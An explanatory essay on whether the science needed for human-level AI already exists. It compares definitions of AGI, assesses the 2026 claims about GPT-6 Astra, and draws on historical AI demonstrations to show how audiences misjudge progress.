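# Have the scientific advances needed for human-level AI been made?

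## The question and the definitions it depends on

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Industry and the press usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces that name to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in the early 2000s. Legg wanted to distinguish broad systems from the programs of the time, which could each learn only one narrow task. He later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan in 2010. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted AGI as its mission in 2015.

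Researchers disagree about whether anyone has made the discoveries that such a system needs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the central ones have been made. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had settled the debate over how far text models could go, saying "it is going to go to AGI". He still expected to do more research, but along a path he could already see. Other researchers think something basic is missing. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn better from it, rather than having to read the whole internet first.

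The view that something is missing has a long history. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, first posted his layman's guide to the field, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, online in 1998 and last revised it in 2007. He reported that most AI researchers believed "new fundamental ideas are required", and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come (McCarthy, 2007). People can schedule work whose steps they know, but not the discovery of a new idea. McCarthy didn't think hardware was the obstacle, since in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He mentioned a minority who thought it would be enough to write many more programs of the existing kind and assemble vast stores of facts, a forerunner of today's belief in scale.

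McCarthy's inference still looks sound, but it rests on a premise about the state of the science, which has since advanced. He wrote that machines could not yet learn much by reading because programs did not understand language well enough, and he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous. Programs have since beaten the best human Go players, and the leading AI systems learn mostly by reading. So at least some of the missing ideas have been found, but it is an open question whether any are still missing.

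### How a large language model learns

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for the weights, and it happens in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Software cuts a huge collection of writing into short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text "the cat sat on the" continues with "mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9. If it gave 0.5,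 the penalty is about 0.7. The program calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Musser explains that a network cannot predict text well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and a checker scores each attempt. The checker may be a known answer, a set of software tests or another model. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution as long as there is a way to recognise a good one. Brockman told Kantrowitz that pretraining gives a model a lot of knowledge, reinforcement learning gives it practice in applying that knowledge, and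 a last round of training refines its behaviour.

The scheme is close to one Alan Turing sketched in 1950. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled how struck he had been by Turing's "child machine", which a teacher would educate with rewards and punishments because no programmer could write down all the rules. McCarthy also knew the proposal and expected somebody would eventually make it work.

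Unlike a child, an LLM normally stops changing once its training ends, because the developer freezes its weights. Whatever the model picks up during a conversation exists only in the text of that conversation, and is lost with it unless the surrounding software saves notes and feeds them back in later. Developers could keep updating the weights, but one set serves many people at once, and continual retraining would be expensive, might overwrite skills the model already had, and would put untested models into use. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe giving models ever longer texts to work from as a way of compensating for missing long-term memory. They judge this inefficient and say it breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

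### Discovery, engineering and scale

The dispute is about only one way AI systems can improve, which is through scientific advances. A scientific advance is a new idea that makes possible something that applying more money, data or computing power to known methods would not. Learning from raw text is a fair example. The programs McCarthy knew best worked from facts that people had written out in logical notation, and even on a computer a million times faster they could not have learned from a library of books. Even this example is arguable, since text prediction is an old idea that produced surprising results only once networks had grown very large.

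Engineering improvement gets more out of what already exists, and the gains can be large. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, ran an OpenAI model with identical weights in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

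Scaling means using more computing power, more data or more weights with essentially the same method. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's specialised chips, and 400,000 more are due to come into service next. OpenAI will be scaling if it uses the new chips to train a bigger model in the same way.

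Real systems mix all of these, and outsiders can rarely tell in what proportion. In the launch text for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research together with large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on the model's behaviour. This does not show whether Astra contains a new idea.

### What the definitions require

How much science is missing also depends on how demanding a definition of human-level AI one uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold.

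The largest survey of AI researchers uses two of the most demanding of these definitions. High-level machine intelligence means that machines outperform people at every task, and full automation of labour means that machines can take over every occupation. The median answers put the two 69 years apart, although one would expect them to arrive at nearly the same time, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from wording. Some authors also use "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much less demanding standard.

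OpenAI's charter sets another standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such work matters to people who don't follow AI benchmarks, but the definition doesn't specify how to count it. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and the answer changes depending on whether physical labour is included. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson found no easier to measure. It leaves open which humans are meant and which abilities are compared. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a third version, a technology able to generate at least $100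 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

François Chollet, the researcher behind ARC Prize's puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns rather than by what it can already do. In ARC Prize's wording, AGI is the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system could in principle meet this definition while knowing very little. But it would not meet it if it needed ten thousand examples to learn a new card game, even if it had memorised how to do every job.

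Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable. They define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they base their list of the abilities this requires on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points divided among narrower abilities. A system earns points for the abilities it shows on tests adapted from those given to people, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. Long-term memory storage, for instance, gives 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for retaining the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall after a delay.

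| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

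The profile is more informative than the total. Between the two models, mathematics rose from 4 points to full marks, while memory storage stayed at zero. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes it, so a high score in one domain offsets a low score in another. A geometric mean would give both models zero because it multiplies the scores together. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could reach 90% and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia. They also concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and they leave out physical skills. People do the grading by hand, so different graders could reach somewhat different totals.

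Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind published a similar scheme in March 2026, also with ten faculties. Kahn reports that, on every faculty, a system must at least match the median person in a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. Strength in one faculty therefore can't make up for weakness in another, and the standard is lower than one based on a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

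These choices determine which scientific advances count as necessary, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether those advances have been made. A model with frozen weights might conceivably do most paid work well enough to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, provided its training had covered the work and its harness stored good notes. The same model would have trouble meeting the ten-domain definition, which requires lasting memory, and Chollet's, which requires the ability to learn anything a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does.

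### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his remark.

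Marcus was plainly right about Huang's post. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked Huang whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang accepted this as a definition of AGI and said it had been achieved, adding that nobody had required the company to stay that valuable. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, observes that the September post does not mention this definition. Brockman's case is less clear. The Next Web credits him with the formula "generally smarter than humans", which would not supply a test, while *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, the scholarly body for AGI research, finds no particular definition, test or threshold in either man's statement.

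The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with standards that other people had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks. The record is uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which looks for creations that a system's designers cannot account for. It says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. It also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the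 proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote.

Astra meets some definitions of AGI, mostly undemanding ones. If AGI means generality at any level of skill, Astra qualifies, and so did its predecessors. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them for. Forrester, a business consultancy, also declared its own definition met. It had described a first stage of "competent" AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is much less than most people would understand by human-level.

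Astra does not meet the survey definitions, which require a system to do every task or every occupation. Those include plumbing and nursing, and a model that operates a computer does neither. OpenAI also fell far short of the $100 billion profit threshold. It reportedly burned $8 billion in cash in 2025 and did not expect to break even until 2030.

The evidence is incomplete for the definitions in between, which are the interesting ones. Nobody has measured what share of economically valuable work Astra does better than people, though its score on AutomationBench is not encouraging. Nobody has shown it building a billion-dollar company either. On Chollet's definition, Astra did very well in the one setting tried, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals, and "any skill"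 covers much more. The published ten-domain scores stop at GPT-5. Astra would surely beat GPT-5's 57%, but if graders treat it as they treated GPT-5, notes in a harness would surely not be enough to earn full marks for memory storage. Even Forrester, which is sympathetic to the claim, says Astra's learning during the puzzles "dies with the run".

Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was far more optimistic about AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults:

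- follow a new film, including when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two call for professional skill:

- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description

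The rest are at the limit of what people can do:

- write books of Pulitzer calibre
- write screenplays of Oscar calibre
- make scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre
- translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges will decide the bet. Each task involves roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Ten wholly separate systems would not count. Brundage and Marcus left out robotics, partly so that the outcome would not depend on hardware. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does.

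The judges have not ruled on Astra. According to an unsigned web summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus counts one or two of the ten tasks as satisfied. That count may be too low. Astra's puzzle results are relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, although the clarified rules for that task require success on 20 out of 20 papers. The list is still an odd test of human-level ability. A system must pass eight tasks, and only six are at or below professional level, so it must pass at least two of the four at the limit of human ability. Almost no living person could do that, so failing the test shows little about whether a system has reached the level of an ordinary adult.

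### Who moves the threshold

Forrester's main complaint is that Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition, yet when Astra appeared he turned to his ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. People have long suspected that the standard shifts as machines improve. Musser describes how the field redrew the line between human and machine after each success, first at chess, then at Go and then at conversation. For decades people took passing the Turing test as "a strong indicator of AGI", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, but hardly anyone would accept it as proof today.

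Raising the standard is sometimes right, though, because a system may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Kahn recalls that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 with almost none of the intended skills. McCarthy thought much the same about chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting enormous amounts of calculation for understanding.

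The opposite complaint is that companies weaken the definition of AGI so that they can announce they have achieved it. They have a financial reason to do so. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and sells the chips on which Astra was trained, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it is more or less here. The complaint predates the present boom. In his lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy protested that colleagues were redefining the field so that people would do parts of the job that a human-level program should do itself. But not everyone who says AGI has arrived has a commercial interest in saying so.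 Semafor reported in April 2026 that the physicist who invented the term had also said it had arrived.

A partial remedy is to check when the standard was written. Marcus's tasks date from 2024, before both Astra and the ten-domain definition, so he did not invent them to deny OpenAI its success. When ARC Prize launched its puzzles, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it said the same after Astra got one. Huang's measure from March, by contrast, had disappeared by September. But an early date only guards against tailoring. Forrester published its criteria a year before Astra, and they were still too easy.

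## Judging what a demonstration shows

Many people judge how close human-level AI is after watching a system do something impressive. A demonstration shows that the system can do a task at least once, under conditions the presenters chose. Viewers have to infer what else the system can do and how much science is still missing, and people have been getting those inferences wrong since the 1950s.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

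On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian keyed sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English within seconds. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs the event. The program translated more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as how to make starch from potatoes, and about a dozen dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other general subjects.

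Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". He also thought 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, a front-page New York Times article, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages.

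The output read well because the program had so little to choose from. It had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, each a word stem or an ending. A typical rule checked a code on a neighbouring entry and then chose between two stored English equivalents or swapped two adjacent items. The stem "ugl-", for instance, can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". According to Hutchins (2004), the sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and no entry had more than two translations. The team had also written dictionary entries and codes specifically to fit the general-interest sentences.

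In 1956, two years after the 1954 demonstration, the CIA began to fund a full-scale project at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation. The new team abandoned the 1954 coding after a few months. In 1962 the project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The funders then set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to investigate. In its report, ALPAC (1966), the committee printed recent output from four systems, followed by some of the 1954 sentences, and judged the 1954 sentences more readable. Two of the newer systems translated the word for onion in a list of plants as "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose. In a test with physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

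The committee also quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but he said it required basic knowledge that nobody had yet, and that when anyone would obtain it was "anybody's guess". The audience in New York could not have told from the sixty fluent sentences that this knowledge was missing.

According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins argues that the committee had also misread the 1954 demonstration. It compared full-scale systems with a showcase built for a small sample of sentences, which made the later work look like a decline. The demonstration therefore made people first too optimistic about machine translation and then too pessimistic. Machine translation eventually became good by learning from huge collections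 of text instead of following hand-written rules.

### What the presenters choose

The simplest way to make a system look better than it is, without faking anything, is to show its best attempt. Suppose a robot manages to fold a shirt one time in five. If its makers film ten attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one good take is about 89%. In general, a system that succeeds with probability p gives at least one success in n attempts with probability

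1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 20%, fourteen takes give a 95% chance of a usable video. At 1%, the same chance requires about 300 takes. Filming that many would be tedious with a robot, but a program can make 300 attempts overnight.

The same calculation shows that a selected clip is weak evidence. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a robot succeeds 20% or 95% of the time. If the makers commit in advance to showing one particular attempt, a success is almost five times as likely from the better robot. If they show the best of ten attempts, the better robot is almost certain to produce a success, but the worse one will produce one 89% of the time, so the clip barely helps the viewer tell them apart. Editing makes the problem worse. A robot with a 20% success rate would get through five shirts in a row about once in 3,000 tries, but if its makers film ten takes of each shirt, they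 have a 57% chance of getting a good take of all five.

These figures assume that each attempt is independent. If the robot fails because it cannot see dark cloth, filming the same black shirt again won't help much. But the makers can switch to a white shirt, and choosing favorable conditions is often a more effective way to get a successful video than choosing among takes.

The classic case is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It conversed in typed English about a simulated table of coloured blocks, pyramids and boxes, moved them when instructed, and explained its actions. The optimism it caused was understandable. In the online discussion *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, one contributor argues that, after the progress of the previous decade, people could reasonably have expected real intelligence to follow fairly soon.

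In *An Interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (Norberg, 1991), Winograd said he had worked through the famous sample conversation line by line. The program would probably have answered someone else's question if it was close to one in the script, but nobody tried to make the program good enough for other people to use. He said the pressure was for "something you could demo", and he thought this pressure had filled the field with Potemkin villages.

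MIT's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* defended miniature worlds like SHRDLU's blocks as better suited than puzzles and games for studying meaning and common sense. But SHRDLU had complete knowledge of every object in its world, which no system has outside such a world. The program's workings were also hard to reuse. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews' *The problem with SHRDLU* notes that Winograd had mixed language handling with planning and other functions, which made general lessons hard to draw.

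Presenters can also leave human help out of view. In the 1960s, ALPAC complained that people increasingly described the US Air Force's translation service as "machine-aided translation", although human editors had to make up for the machine's deficiencies. The committee thought it would be more honest to call it "human-aided machine translation". In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched it fetch a bottle of water and load a dishwasher, but a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it, and loading three items took about five minutes. 1X was open about the operator, but someone who saw only a short clip could easily have missed this.

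Some of the help comes from the user. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who once ran MIT's main AI laboratory, points out that a search engine offers several results and relies on the person to pick a good one. It would look much less clever if it had to give a single answer. A chatbot user who asks three times and posts the best reply supplies the same kind of judgement, probably without noticing.

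### What the audience adds

Even an honest, unedited demonstration can mislead, because people judge machines as they judge one another. Brooks describes this habit as confusing performance, which is what a system did on one occasion, with competence, the wider ability that would carry over to other occasions. When a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, a visitor will readily ask the same person how to pay on the bus. This works well with people, because people who have one ability tend to have certain others.

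Inferring broader abilities from a single performance works badly with machines. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know what shape a Frisbee is, whether anyone can eat it, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer any of those questions. People who heard about the captions assumed the programs had this related knowledge too.

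Current models easily answer all of Brooks's Frisbee questions, and his description of AI systems as "incredibly narrow" no longer fits them. But his argument depends only on machines having different combinations of abilities from people, and they still do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better at research-level mathematics than at operating a computer, which would be odd for a human mathematician.

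The same habit also leads people to underestimate systems. The Conversation describes an image recogniser that very confidently labelled a picture of a school bus lying on its side as a snowplough. A person who did that would know next to nothing about vehicles. But the recogniser could still have been very good at identifying upright buses, so this one mistake is weak evidence about its overall ability.

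People are more likely to infer understanding from conversation than from any other task. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's own phrases into questions. If a user typed that they were unhappy, ELIZA might ask how long they had been unhappy. It had no information about unhappiness or anything else. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Researchers now call the tendency to read understanding into fluent text the ELIZA effect.

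The comparison with ELIZA shows that fluency is poor evidence for or against understanding. It can't settle whether modern LLMs understand anything, because they are far more complex than ELIZA was. For most of history, a person who wrote a lucid paragraph on contract law had almost certainly studied some law. An LLM writes just as lucidly when it is wrong, so readers have to check the content separately.

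The names that researchers give to their programs have a similar effect on the researchers themselves. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who labelled part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the part G0034 to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything (quoted in Mitchell 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). *Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples, in which a program seems to contain some psychology because it stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming "state of mind" to G1073 shows that the program contains only a link between two tokens.

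Ordinary verbs cause the same trouble. Brooks uses Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for words like "learn" that have many different meanings. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and both are different from a program adjusting its weights. Mitchell recalls an IBM executive saying that Watson, the company's quiz-playing system, could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

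McDermott's test, which is to redescribe a system in neutral words and see whether a real ability remains, is still useful, and a system can pass it. Developers say that their models "think" before answering. In neutral words, the models generate extra text before they give an answer. Researchers have found that this extra text makes answers to hard problems considerably more accurate, so the ability is real even under the neutral description.

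OpenAI failed a test of this kind in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had located existing papers that contained the answers. Weil deleted the post. The word "found" can describe a search or a discovery, and OpenAI's staff had mistaken a good search for a discovery. Sceptics who concluded that AI could not solve such problems were also soon proved wrong, when AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026.

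McDermott also made fun of a researcher who lists the faults of version I of a program and then behaves as if version II already existed. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, thinks this habit does particular harm because it discourages others from doing the work. Audiences similarly treat a weakness as solved when a presenter admits it and says the next release will fix it, though the presenter may be far from knowing how.

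### A first step and the distance left

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron, a learning machine devised by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. After about fifty trials, it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) was more technical but only slightly more restrained. It said that an ordinary IBM 704 computer had calculated how a perceptron would respond to various shapes, and that the experiments had confirmed all the main predictions of Rosenblatt's theory.

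A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights when it gives a wrong answer, but no amount of training will let it solve some easy problems. One such problem has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and requires a "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then t cannot be negative, because the answer must be "no" when both inputs are 0. Both a and b must be greater than t, because the answer must be "yes" when either input alone is 1. Since t is not negative, a + b is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1.

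Minsky and Seymour Papert published a thorough analysis of such limits in 1969. By then Rosenblatt's laboratory had built the machine, which filled a room, had 400 light sensors and did the work of roughly one neuron. The laboratory had also tried to teach it to tell photographs of men from photographs of women. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, it classified George Harrison as a woman because of his hair.

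Rosenblatt was still right about the basic approach. Today's AI systems are networks of many layers of perceptron-like units, and they can talk, see and write. But getting there took more than half a century and required ways to train many layers at once, graphics chips, and data from the internet. Nobody watching the card demonstration in 1958 could have worked out how much more was needed, or what.

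Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who in 1951 at MIT became the first person appointed to work on machine translation, later criticised AI researchers for what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success shows that further work will reach the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that first-step thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in". Climbing a hill does not give anyone reason to think that they will reach the sky if they keep going. Dreyfus drew a much stronger conclusion, that AI may not be possible at all, but the warning makes sense without it. To base a forecast on a first success, one has to know how much work the goal requires in total and whether any obstacle would prevent it.

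Dostert called his Georgetown translation program a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight. A first step means a lot when it has every essential part in crude form, as the Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 did. It took off under its own power, and its pilot could control it. After sixteen more years of mostly engineering work, two airmen flew non-stop across the Atlantic. The Georgetown program lacked essential parts of a translator. It did not analyse grammar, even to distinguish nouns from verbs, and it contained no knowledge of the world with which to choose among meanings.

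Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. They include wishful mnemonics, the belief that each narrow success lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and the assumption that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging" domains, and Gary Marcus answered that charades would be far harder for a computer. People hardly notice the work their brains do when they see, move and read one another's intentions, because evolution has made it effortless. A machine that proves a theorem therefore impresses people more than one that clears a table, even if clearing the table requires more undiscovered science.

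The last of Mitchell's four fallacies is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and that a machine could have it without a body. Mitchell's argument against this idea is the least convincing of the four. Mitchell cites good evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thought draws on the body and the emotions, but that doesn't show that a machine has to think the same way, and LLMs have learned to do a great deal of abstract work mostly from text.

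Scepticism can also go too far. Mitchell's 2021 paper listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and ChatGPT came out late the next year. The paper also quoted Shane Legg's 2008 forecast of human-level AI by the mid-2020s as an example of optimism. That forecast now looks much less foolish, whichever definition of human-level AI one prefers.

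### Who gains from a good demonstration

The people who stage a demonstration usually need something from the audience. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim in 1954 was to attract research funds, and that he succeeded. IBM had a new commercial computer to publicise. It said in its press release that a handful of researchers had been working on machine translation for almost a decade, though the idea was only about seven years old. Many newspapers copied the wording.

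Reporters also made their own selection. The program translated over sixty sentences, but Hutchins could find no more than twelve in all the reports of the time. Most newspapers skipped quickly over the chemistry and quoted the sentences on politics, thought and military courts, which made better stories. The program had no general method for translating those sentences, so the selection gave readers a false picture without anyone needing to lie.

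Brooks finds the same process in universities. Researchers show that a program can do one narrow task and describe it with a broad word for a human ability. The press office leaves out how narrow the task was, and headline writers claim that machines can now do everything the word covers. This can happen even when the original paper is carefully worded.

Rival researchers have reason to challenge inflated claims, which can hurt everyone in the field. In 1954, other translation groups were dismissive and disliked seeing research conducted through newspapers. Thirty years later, McDermott warned that the AI boom of the time might end in a backlash so severe that nobody would fund anything connected with AI. Mitchell notes that such an "AI winter" arrived about five years afterwards. Critics have interests too. A public sceptic gains attention from each exposed exaggeration and loses some with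 each advance, so neither a critic's motives nor a company's can substitute for evidence.

### Demonstrations that deserved belief

Some demonstrations of real advances have met with more doubt than they deserved. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs using a thousand categories. A program got a picture wrong if none of its five guesses was the correct label. The Toronto network was wrong on 15.3% of the pictures, and the next-best entry on 26.2%.

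Neural networks were unfashionable in computer vision, and some experts in the field questioned whether ImageNet was a good test of seeing. The Frisbee questions show that they had reason for doubt, but they underestimated the advance. A year later most of the leading entrants were using networks of the same kind, and by 2015 the best error rate was below 4%. The methods then spread to speech, translation and eventually LLMs.

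OpenAI's o3 is a more complicated example. In December 2024, before outsiders could freely use the model, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on the first generation of ARC Prize's puzzles, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. GPT-4o, the company's main model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Sceptics objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the published examples of the ARC puzzles, that the larger run was extremely expensive, and that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.

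The sceptics were wrong about what mattered most in the o3 results, which showed that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning could produce large gains on unfamiliar problems. Within months every leading laboratory was working this way, and by September 2026 Astra had nearly completed a third and much harder generation of the ARC Prize puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had seemed to support the sceptics. ARC Prize measured 53% on its puzzles at the medium setting, and the research group Epoch AI measured about 10% on FrontierMath. But the released model was different from the one demonstrated earlier and used less computing.

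The ImageNet and o3 results differed from the 1954 translations in three ways. Someone other than the developer ran the test or held the answers, at least for the ImageNet photographs and the ARC puzzles. Each score summarised many items, so no one could select a flattering example. The improvement over earlier systems was also too large to explain by chance. These results were good evidence that a method had started to do something earlier methods could not, but they did not prove that human-level AI was near.

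### Questions to put to a demonstration

These cases suggest what a viewer should try to find out:

- How many attempts were there, and who chose the one on show?
- Who chose the task, and did the developers know it in advance?
- What did people do that the audience could not see?
- What did the system do, in words that would not flatter it?
- Have outsiders obtained the same result, including on slightly different tasks?
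- Does the rest of the way need only more work, or also an idea that nobody has?

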